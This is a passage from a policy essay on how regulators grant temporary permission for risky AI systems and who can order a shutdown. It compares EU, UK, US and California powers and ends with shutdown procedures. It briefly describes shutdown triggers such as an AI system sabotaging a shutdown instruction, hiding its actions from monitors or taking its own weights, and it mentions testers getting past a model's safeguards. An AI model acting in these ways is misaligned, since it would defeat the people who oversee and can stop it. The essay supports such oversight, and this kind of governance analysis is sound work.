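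By late 2001, according to the anti-nuclear group NIRS, cracks had been found at every other American plant like Davis-Besse. NRC staff drafted an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by December 31. Its owner, FirstEnergy, replied that the inspection could safely wait until the reactor stopped for refuelling at the end of March 2002, relying on its own earlier inspections of the lid and on calculations that an accident was unlikely. The two sides agreed on a shutdown by February 16, 47 days after the date in the draft order. FirstEnergy also agreed to precautions in the meantime, such as running the reactor slightly cooler, and the NRC shelved the order.

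When FirstEnergy inspected the lid, it found cracked nozzles and, in March, a cavity beside one of them. Boric acid in the leaking water had eaten through the full thickness of the steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the high-pressure water inside. GAO, Congress's auditor, described this as the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The NRC sent a special inspection team and required the company to get its approval before restarting the plant. The plant restarted two years later.

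#### Why the NRC allowed the delay

The NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, concluded that senior officials had "strong justification" for ordering an early shutdown, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* (2002). According to the trade magazine ENR, the inspector general found that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The inspector general also found that the agency had informally begun to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant. It should have been enough that the owner couldn't give reasonable assurance of safety.

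NRC chairman Richard Meserve called the report "seriously inaccurate and misleading". In its reply, the NRC (2003) argued that the order had become unnecessary and that it was unfair to treat the staff's preparations for it as a sign of anything improper.

Meserve may have been right about the staff's motives, but GAO's main criticisms don't depend on them. GAO found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant. Staff had used guidance meant for licence changes, and hadn't always followed it. They underestimated the risk, and even their estimate was higher than the agency normally accepts. The NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft report lacked balance, and disagreed with two of its five recommendations, including one to write guidance for shutdown decisions. The NRC did improve its inspectors' training and the way it passes on lessons from earlier faults.

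#### Which checks failed

The NRC relied heavily on the owner's account when it gave permission. Earlier inspections couldn't show that the lid was sound, because boric acid deposits had covered parts of it. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing for more time. A proper inspection would have shown whether the lid was sound, but it required the shutdown that the company wanted to postpone. An AI regulator has less excuse for relying on the developer's account, because testers can attack a copy of a model while the original stays in service.

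The precautions also addressed the wrong danger. Running the reactor cooler made sense for a cracked nozzle, but it couldn't repair a lid that had already corroded. Conditions for running an AI system would have the same weakness if they covered only the safeguard bypass that testers had reported. The regulator should ask what else might be wrong if that safeguard failed.

Officials may reasonably count the cost of a shutdown. But the inspector general's finding concerned the owner's finances, not a shortage of electricity, and GAO found that staff had generally not documented how they applied the guidance they borrowed. A regulator that wants to count an operator's lost revenue should record the figure in the document granting permission, where others can challenge it.

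The end date was the part of the arrangement that worked, because it required the reactor to shut down about six weeks earlier than FirstEnergy had asked. During those weeks, the reactor would have been running with a hole in its lid that nobody knew about.

### The US government's own AI systems

In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to test and monitor any AI that could affect people's safety or rights. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) required agencies to have these safeguards in place by December 1, 2024 or stop using the system, unless an extension or waiver applied.

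OMB granted the extensions, for up to a year. The agency had to explain why it couldn't comply, how it was limiting the risk in the meantime and how it would eventually comply. OMB said it would not renew the extensions. The agency's chief AI officer could grant waivers, but only after finding in writing that meeting a requirement "would increase risks to safety or rights overall" or would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer couldn't delegate this decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

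The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* reports that by December 16, 2024, agencies had reported more than 1,700 uses of AI and identified 227 that affected rights or safety. OMB granted extensions for 206 of them. Agencies most often needed more time to arrange independent evaluations, reduce emerging risks and complete impact assessments. OMB also considered whether refusing an extension would interrupt critical government services, but the published figures don't show how many extensions depended on that.

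The extensions would have run out by December 1, 2025. But in April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memo still required agencies to stop non-compliant uses in the covered category, now called "high-impact", and gave them 365 days to comply. A system whose one-year extension OMB had promised not to renew could therefore run without the full safeguards until April 3, 2026, four months longer.

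The waiver test also stayed the same. Unlike applicants for the Pentagon's exemptions for Claude, an agency doesn't have to show that nothing else could do the job. Waivers have no expiry date. The chief AI officer who grants one must certify each year that it is still valid, and can keep doing so indefinitely. The memo is better on accountability, since a named person must sign to accept the risk of each high-impact use. Agencies must also assess the effects of not using the AI, which would be a useful starting point for anyone who later had to judge a shutdown.

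#### Why there were so few waivers

After the April deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that most agencies mentioned no waivers. The Energy Department was one of the few using one, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it didn't class the tool as high-impact. The department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review, and the entry that FedScoop quotes gives no reason.

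Some agencies did stop using systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and reported on its safeguards for the 90 still in service. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short.

Other agencies could reclassify a system, which was easier than applying for a waiver to keep it running. The Energy Department moved two Copilot assistants out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may have been correct, but they removed the duty to comply with the category's requirements. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that the health department put only two of nearly 450 uses in that category. It had dropped the few it flagged a year earlier, although FedScoop couldn't tell whether any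 of them belonged in the category.

Some agencies were late. Before the deadline, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. FedScoop reported that immigration officers were using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, while its assessment was unfinished. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the app, updated its AI inventory months after the April deadline. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, one of the department's agencies had downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explanation and erased its earlier entries about safeguards.

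The number of waivers is therefore a poor measure of how often agencies leave non-compliant systems on. An agency that issues a waiver must write a risk assessment and tell OMB, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also requires a public summary of each waiver. An agency can avoid most of this work by missing a deadline or quietly downgrading a system's label. OMB could fix this by requiring the same written reasons for a downgrade as for a waiver, and by treating a missed deadline as a decision to stop using the system.

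Homeland Security has since loosened its policy. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the revised version lets the chief AI officer waive any of the department's own requirements, including its bans on particular uses. The officer has to document the reasons and can't override the law or governmentwide rules, so M-25-21 still applies. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that experts were alarmed. The department's record makes their concern easier to understand. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department has failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

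### European permissions for AI and chemicals

The European Union's AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before anyone sells them or puts them into service. Article 46 lets a national authority permit a particular system for a limited period while that assessment is under way. The authority can do this only for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect people's lives and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. It must tell the European Commission and the other member states, which then have 15 days to object.

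In an emergency, police or civil protection authorities may start using a system without permission and request it during use or soon after. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. This rule makes it less tempting to start without permission and argue for it later, because they would lose the results if refused.

Article 46 would be little help to the company in the opening example. An authority can use it only after concluding that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements for high-risk systems. A hospital could therefore rely on it to put a sound system into service before the required procedure is finished, but not to keep running a system whose safeguards were known to have failed.

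Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, the EU can put substances that regulators consider dangerous on an authorisation list. Companies must stop using a listed substance after a "sunset date" unless they have permission. A company that can't show it adequately controls the risk must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Its application must include an analysis of the alternatives. Each authorisation has a review period, commonly four, seven or twelve years, and usually comes with conditions such as monitoring.

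Courts have enforced the requirement on alternatives. In 2016 the Commission authorised certain uses of two lead chromate pigments, and Sweden challenged the decision. The EU's General Court annulled it in 2019 because the Commission hadn't properly established that there were no alternatives. The court held that an applicant hasn't proved its case if doubts remain about that. The Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2021. If the same rule applied to AI, a hospital unsure whether an older model was good enough would have to try it rather than keep using the risky one.

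REACH deals less well with how an authorisation ends. A company that submits its review report at least 18 months before the review period ends keeps its authorisation until the Commission decides, even if that takes years. This prevents a factory from having to close because officials are slow, but it also means that an operator benefits from every delay, including any caused by the volume of paper it submits. For an AI system, it would be better to let the permission lapse unless someone renews it, and to require the regulator to decide a week before it expires.

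### How a temporary permission becomes permanent

Suppose the only lasting solution is to move customers to a safer model, which disrupts their work for 30 days. An abrupt move costs $1.7 billion and a move with prepared fallbacks costs $500 million, based on the earlier figures for a 30-day stop. If the chance of disaster is 0.1%, each 30 days with the risky model has an expected loss of $1 billion.

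If the regulator allows 30 more days and customers use them to prepare, the total is $1.5 billion ($1 billion in expected loss and $500 million for a prepared move), plus the cost of the preparations. An abrupt move costs $1.7 billion, so the extension is better as long as the preparations cost less than $200 million. If nobody prepares, the regulator will have accepted the $1 billion of expected loss for nothing and will still face an abrupt move.

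At that point, another 30 days at an expected loss of $1 billion looks cheaper than moving, and it will look cheaper the next month too. After a year, the expected loss is about $12 billion, seven times the cost of moving on the first day, although each renewal seemed sensible when the regulator granted it. The mistake is to compare stopping with only one more month of operation when the operator will probably ask for another.

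Other pressures also favor renewal. Dependence on the system may grow during the approved period. An official who approved operation once has to explain what changed if she refuses the next time. The operator can also point to a longer record without incidents, though a few more months add little evidence that the system is safe.

A ban on renewals is only a partial solution. OMB had one until a new memo replaced it. If losing the model on the expiry date would still harm patients, an official who promised not to renew will probably renew anyway, and the hospital knows it. A rule that each renewal must cover less than the last is more believable. For example, once half of the missing nurses have started work, the hospital might keep the model only for night shifts. Someone more senior than the original official should decide on each renewal, after reviewing what the operator did with the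 time it already had.

### A model permission

The hospital group's permission might look like this, with invented details.

| Term | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Decision | A named official signs the permission and publishes the reasons, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. |
| Scope | Referral staff may use the model to sort referrals. The company closes it to anonymous users. |
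| Extra safeguards | Staff can log in only from hospital computers. The company turns off the model's ability to write code or operate other software. |
| Monitoring | Reviewers who don't work for the company read a random sample of requests every day and search all of them for signs of an attack. |
| Immediate stop | Access ends if anyone obtains attack code through a hospital account, if testers get around the new restrictions, or if the monitoring fails for more than an hour. |
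| Ending the dependence | The group sets aside money for four more nurses on each shift before the permission begins, and reports every week how many have started. |
| Expiry | The hospital's access keys stop working after 21 days unless the regulator approves new ones. |

The group should also hold an eight-hour drill during the second week. If eight of the ten nurses are in place by then and start as the drill begins, they can sort 32 of the 40 referrals that arrive each hour. The backlog will reach 64 after eight hours, and the last referral will wait two hours, which is within the four-hour limit. The drill would be safe for patients and would show whether the nurses work at the expected speed.

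The hospital and the regulator will probably disagree most about the immediate stop. If the model is stopped in the first week, the group will have only its original six nurses, who need two hours to start work. As in the earlier example, referrals that arrive more than three hours after the model stops will wait more than four hours. The group therefore needs an emergency arrangement, such as sending urgent referrals to a neighbouring hospital. A sensitive trigger could disrupt care over a false alarm, but requiring proof would repeat the NRC's error at Davis-Besse. One compromise is to block the suspicious account at once and cut off the rest of the hospital if nobody can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI adopted the same time limit for the most serious alerts in its research.

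The electricity company would be harder to accommodate because it uses the model to look for intruders, and may need some of the abilities that the hospital can do without. Its permission to keep using the model would have to rely more on supervision, perhaps with a contractor running the model on an isolated part of the network. To end its dependence, the company might plan to test another supplier's model, but only if that model doesn't have the same fault.

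The regulator should refuse permission if the restrictions wouldn't work, for example because attackers can already break into approved accounts. It should also be wary of an operator that wants extra time but won't pay for a replacement. That operator is in effect asking to keep the system permanently, so the regulator should assess the risk over years instead of weeks.

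## Who can order a shutdown

The hospital group's permission was based on the assumption that a regulator could shut off everyone else's access to the model. Few governments can do that yet. The European Union has a power of this kind, the US government improvised one using its export laws, and Britain and California are still debating whether to create one.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately from the systems that companies build with them. The European Commission supervises the models. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to meet its duties under the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls this a request, but a developer that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers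 since August 2, 2026.

The Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated" concern about a risk to the EU as a whole, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce that risk. To have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, it only has to find the measure "necessary and appropriate". It could therefore act on the testers' finding in the opening example before any attack took place, though probably not quickly. Unless the matter is urgent, the developer gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides, and it can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

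National authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build with the models, such as the hospital's referral tool. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a system dangerous and in breach of the Act can order a company to correct it, withdraw it (stop supplying it) or recall it (take it back from people who already have it) within 15 working days at most. The authority can give the order to a customer as well as to the developer. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can ban the system, and the Commission and other member states then have three months to object. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 20 will also require developers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system as soon as they have reason to think it breaks those rules, without waiting for an order.

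None of these articles requires an authority to count the patients a shutdown would harm. EU authorities have to act proportionately, so a hospital's needs are a legitimate argument against a recall. But the right to a hearing belongs to whoever receives the order, so if that is the developer, no one has to consult the hospital.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models has a simpler rule, under which signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. A signatory that admitted a risk was unacceptable but asked to carry on because customers depended on the model would be breaking its promise. The rule's weakness is that each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

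*Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar column by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, presents EU law as an alternative to a kill switch. It cites Article 55, which requires developers to keep assessing and reducing risks and contains no "red button". The column describes Article 55 fairly but omits Article 93.

### Britain's proposed last-resort power

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, but only those that companies choose to hand over. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in October 2026 that AISI can't stop a company from releasing a model the institute considers dangerous, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

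Earlier in the year, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed giving ministers "last-resort powers" through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs and the campaign group ControlAI supported him, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations that let a minister shut down a data centre, or only an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach or failure of an important computer network. There would also have to be a reasonable likelihood of the breach or failure causing large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

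Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could reopen only once they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The minister would have to give Parliament the reasons within seven days and try to arrange a debate.

The clause wouldn't cover the opening example, because the testers had shown what attackers could do but nobody had yet broken into anything. It also applies only to AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the amendment would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, but the clause wouldn't apply to a system its developer kept in the laboratory.

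An operator could ask the High Court to cancel or change a minister's action, or to award compensation, but only when the minister was enforcing the rules against an operator suspected of breaking them. The clause provides no such route for challenging the emergency order itself, although an operator could presumably still seek ordinary judicial review. The enforcement powers are very broad. Skipping a required drill would be an offence, and the regulations could let a minister close the premises of an operator who seemed about to commit an offence.

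A minister could cite disruption to essential services as a reason to shut a system down, but would not have to consider the disruption that the shutdown itself would cause. A hospital could not use the High Court route, which is open only to the operator or provider.

#### The other services in the building

A data centre usually runs many companies' software. *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an article in the financial technology trade publication A-Team Insight, objects that closing one could interrupt trading, settlement and record-keeping unrelated to the dangerous system. The dangerous system might also keep running, because companies design important software to move to another region when a building fails, and an ordered closure affects the software in much the same way as a power cut.

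Sobel's clause partly addresses this by letting the minister stop only the AI system. But a data centre operator that rents out machines may not know what its customers run on them. A-Team Insight warns that without good records and tested procedures, officials may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system on and disabling services far beyond it. The emergency exercises could prevent that if operators practised isolating one customer's system. Practising only how to cut power to the whole building would be much less useful.

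The clause lacks a duty to use the narrowest measure that works, and the objection is therefore a good reason to add one. It is a weaker reason to reject the power entirely, because even closing the building could be justified in a bad enough emergency.

#### The government's refusal

The bill passed the Commons on June 16 and moved to the Lords, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power, arguing that ministers had no clear legal authority to order an emergency shutdown. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that his amendment also covered data centres and that he wanted to halt a "runaway system" before it could damage critical infrastructure.

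The government refused, and its spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). This is the argument that rivals would carry on, applied to countries. It is convincing for a model that runs in Virginia, but not for a system that is attacking hospitals from a data centre outside London, which is the kind of emergency the amendments were mainly for. The government could reply that the power would rarely matter because most of the leading developers are foreign, but the power is meant for rare emergencies.

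On October 19 the government tabled an AI amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products anywhere in the world. Such inspections and tests would improve the evidence for a shutdown, but someone would still need the authority to order one.

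A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British law. The committee's MPs want a new regulator that could pause dangerous training, prohibit a release and suspend a running service whose risks nobody can control, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. At the end of November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that people must be able to intervene in AI systems when they find problems. But he was proposing this for an international agreement in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

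### The United States

#### Export controls

The Commerce Department, which controls exports, issued the order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Export law governs who may receive a technology and has no specific provision for shutting one down. The department didn't have to publish a finding or consider anyone who relied on the models, and it needed only hours to act. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court, though a company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional.

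Congressman Ted Lieu called the department's use of an export law awkward, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). He and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, have proposed a government power designed for shutting down AI systems.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under their bill, the Homeland Security secretary could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model after a "covered incident". Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* gives the example of a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitors, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended behaviour that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage would also count. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and fit the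 order to the danger. A first order might only disable one ability or reduce the system's computing power.

The bill deals with dependence more directly than the European and British texts. It could require a company to move services that rely on the model to a backup or an earlier version. For the hospital group, that could solve the whole problem, if the older model sorts referrals well enough and doesn't share the fault.

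According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, the sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face and the cyber abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as reasons for the bill, but it might not have applied to either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident has to happen outside structured testing, while the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Amazon's researchers deliberately got past Fable 5's safeguards, which doesn't resemble any of the published triggers. The bill also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If the revenue threshold applies to each model separately, every new release would be exempt at first.

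Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is a long time if officials need the report before they can order an emergency stop. The fines may also be too small. The maximum for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day, or $600 million over 30 days. In the earlier example, a 30-day stop cost the company itself $800 million, so defying the order would be $200 million cheaper. Defiance would presumably have other consequences, such as lawsuits, but a company shouldn't be able to save money by ignoring an emergency order.

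Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the opposite complaint in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He expects companies to do what the government requires and then stop competing on safety. He also thinks officials are more likely to misuse the power than to stop an intrusion with it. Some evidence supports this second worry. A federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in retaliation for its public criticism. An official who could switch off a company's main product could punish it much more effectively. The bill's narrow triggers give some protection against such misuse, and widening them to cover cases like Fable 5 would weaken that protection.

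In late November the bill was still in a House committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

#### California

California nearly required a shutdown capability in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The bill would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to promptly shut down every copy they controlled and to state in writing when they would do so. When shutting a model down, they would have had to consider, as appropriate, whether this could disrupt critical infrastructure.

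That last requirement would have put the dependence argument into law, but with no instructions for testing it. The developer would have judged how much its own customers depended on its model, and could easily have overestimated this if it was reluctant to lose revenue. A better version would have required the developer to find out, before any emergency, which hospitals and power companies used its model and what they would use instead.

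In November 2026 Newsom published recommendations that revive part of the bill he had vetoed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that large developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. State officials could also order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger passed. The state's emergency office would investigate afterwards.

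Much of the evidence would come from licensed auditors, who would give the state their unredacted findings. Rif Saurous of METR told a state hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers that give them work. The governor's advisers therefore suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself. They also want companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the 15 days California law now allows.

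None of this is law yet, and California can't currently order such a shutdown. Congress could also weaken the plan. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. California might then have the power to order a shutdown but lack much of the information it needs to use it. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stronger rules, but no bill text has followed, according to Broadband Breakfast.

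### When the company can't carry out the order

A shutdown order is useful only if the company that receives it can stop the system. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, the Commons committee asked OpenAI and Anthropic on October 13, 2026, how they would respond to a warning from AISI or from the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 or GCHQ. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company would investigate immediately and could halt the model's training or deployment if it controlled the model. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said it would withdraw a model if an agency gave it convincing evidence of danger. Both said that developers don't always control models that other companies host.

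The promises are worth having, but each company would decide for itself whether it was convinced. Anthropic wasn't convinced by the finding against Fable 5. Both witnesses told the committee that voluntary commitments weren't enough. Google DeepMind's representative wouldn't back a legal framework when MPs asked him directly, and Meta's representative pointed to Britain's existing regulators.

The witnesses' warning about hosts applies to every power described here. If a cloud company runs the model, the developer may have to ask the company to stop, and their contract may not require it to. Article 93 applies to developers, while Sobel's clause avoids the problem by applying to data centres, but only those in Britain. The American bill covers companies that operate a system and sell access to it, which could include a large cloud company. A host that earned less than $500 million from the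 same model would not be covered. A regulator would do better to send the order to the developer and every known host at the same time.

Even developers may not have finished building the controls for their own systems. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI told members of Congress that its engineers were still developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI is building ‘automated shutdown’ capabilities for AI tools*.

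#### Orders from abroad

Customers can also lose access to a model because of an order from a government that isn't accountable to them. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that, after the American restrictions in June, a British parliamentary committee warned that the country "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that reliance on foreign suppliers gives other countries an effective kill switch over Britain's infrastructure. Boost has a commercial interest in this argument, but the June order supports it. A British hospital planning for an interruption should assume that US officials who have never heard of it could cause one without notice.

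A national order has the opposite limitation. The EU can have a model removed from the European market, but the developer can keep selling it everywhere else. Attackers elsewhere could still use the model against European companies. Some people in the EU would also get around the block, as programmers in Italy did when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there in 2023.

#### Published weights

No order can recall a model whose weights have been published, and the Commons committee notes that developers, particularly Chinese ones, are releasing more of these models.

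A government could still tell the developer to stop distributing the files and order cloud companies in its territory to stop running them. That would mostly disrupt large commercial services, including any that hospitals use, because they need many chips and are easy to find. Many of the users affected would be harmless, and the order would do little to stop a criminal running a copy on a rented machine abroad. Shutting down a model like this could therefore remove almost none of the risk, so the case for stopping a hospital from using it would be weak.

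The last good chance to stop such a model is therefore before its developer publishes it. The committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap in the law. A regulator can reasonably demand much stronger evidence of safety for a release that nobody can undo.

### Choosing between the designs

The powers differ most clearly in how they would treat the company in the opening example.

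| Power | Is the testers' finding enough? | How soon could the model stop? | Who could correct a mistake? | Must officials consider the hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93 | Probably, if the Commission's evaluation supports it | Probably weeks, or less if urgent | EU courts | Only as part of acting proportionately |
| UK, new clause 12 (proposed) | No, because there has been no breach or failure | As soon as the data centre can obey | Judicial review, with a report to Parliament | No |
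| US export controls | Yes, with no published evidence | Within hours | Mainly the Commerce Department | No |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Probably not | As soon as practicable | The Homeland Security secretary, and presumably the courts | Partly: the company may have to provide a backup |
| California (proposed) | Only if it shows that a catastrophe is imminent | At once | A court, while the order stays in force | Only through the "least restrictive" rule |

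The new emergency powers would mostly be useless after an early finding, because they require an incident or an imminent catastrophe. The regulator would have to choose between the EU's slow procedure and something like the export order, which is fast but has almost no safeguards. Yet officials still have time at this stage to test whether the hospital actually depends on the model, and a short suspension could do the most good then.

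A minister can act quickly and has to answer to voters, but may want to punish or protect a company. Under the Commons committee's proposal, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. This would make retaliation harder, because a minister with a grudge would need the regulator's cooperation.

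Most of the safeguards are designed to prevent or correct mistaken shutdowns, since a company that loses its product will go to court. There is usually no one to challenge a mistaken decision to leave a system on, like the NRC's at Davis-Besse. The AI Act partly fixes this by letting anyone complain to a national authority about a breach, and by letting a panel of independent scientists formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

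A better emergency power would let a regulator suspend a system for seven days on a specific, documented finding. The order would lapse after that unless a judge extended it after hearing from the developer, the host and the most dependent customers. On the earlier figures, a mistaken seven-day suspension would cost $550 million, compared with $1.7 billion for 30 days. The hospital group would still need a way to get through that week, so the regulator should have to check whether the hospital can stay connected before signing the order.

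## Carrying out a shutdown

A company that might have to suspend a model within hours needs to know in advance who uses it, who is authorized to order the suspension, which customers to phone first, what those customers will use instead, and where every copy of the model is running.

In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues made an early attempt to set out the procedure. They borrowed its four phases (preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery) from cybersecurity, where companies already had routines for responding to break-ins. In the execution phase, the developer chooses among five kinds of measure. It can limit who uses the model, how often they use it, which features they have or what they use it for, or it can shut the model down. The hospital group's permission combined several of these measures.

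The framework is a starting point, as its scenarios are invented and it does not specify who should have the authority to stop a model or how dangerous the model must be before they do. It also warns that companies' reluctance to withdraw a widely used model can do damage long before an incident, by leading them to neglect their tools for stopping it or to set too high a threshold for using them.

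Companies have since adopted parts of the procedure. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Nvidia's plans to return a model to an earlier version or withdraw it if serious misuse emerges, and to hold regular safety drills. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, examined the services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google most closely and found that two of the three offer a way to suspend or revoke a running deployment. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still describes the response to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised. It calls for tested playbooks for developers, the organisations that use their models, and regulators.

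A fuller procedure has eight steps: prepare, decide, restrict, switch customers to their fallbacks, stop, verify, review, and then restore or retire the model. Preparation is the longest step.

### Removing whatever blocks the off switch

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) study an imaginary AI company that lets a coding agent work on its own software. They apply methods of hazard analysis from older safety-critical industries. One of the eight hazards they identify is that other things come to depend on the system in ways that prevent a safe rollback (a return to an earlier version) or shutdown. They derive a requirement with three parts:

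- No technical or operational dependency may prevent a rollback or an emergency shutdown at any time.
- If one already does, the company must detect it and restore its ability to stop the system before the system does any more safety-relevant work.
- If harm has already resulted, the company must stop or isolate the system by other means, such as shutting down the machines, cutting the network connection or revoking credentials. It must then remove the dependency before putting the system back into service.

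A company can easily make its systems depend on a model by accident. Suppose a provider uses its own model to approve every change to its software. If it stops the model, its engineers can't install a repair or start an older version. The provider could discover this in advance by switching the model off in a test copy of its systems and seeing what else stops working.

The hospital group's switch still works, but if a stop would endanger patients and no official is willing to order one, the result is much the same. Read literally, the second part of the requirement would then take the referral tool away until the hospital had a fallback, causing the harm the hospital fears. Carlucci and colleagues wrote the rule for a company's internal agents, where a halt mainly delays engineers. A more workable version for a hospital would let the tool run for a short period, provided the hospital uses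 that time to regain the ability to stop it. The extra nurses in the hospital group's permission serve that purpose.

The emergency methods vary in how much else they disrupt. Revoking one customer's credentials affects only that customer, but cutting a network connection may take down other services, and shutting down machines abruptly can destroy records. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, lists preserving evidence and keeping the service running as incident response tasks. Engineers should therefore copy the logs first if that takes minutes, but they shouldn't leave a dangerous model running for hours to save them.

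### Keeping a weaker system ready

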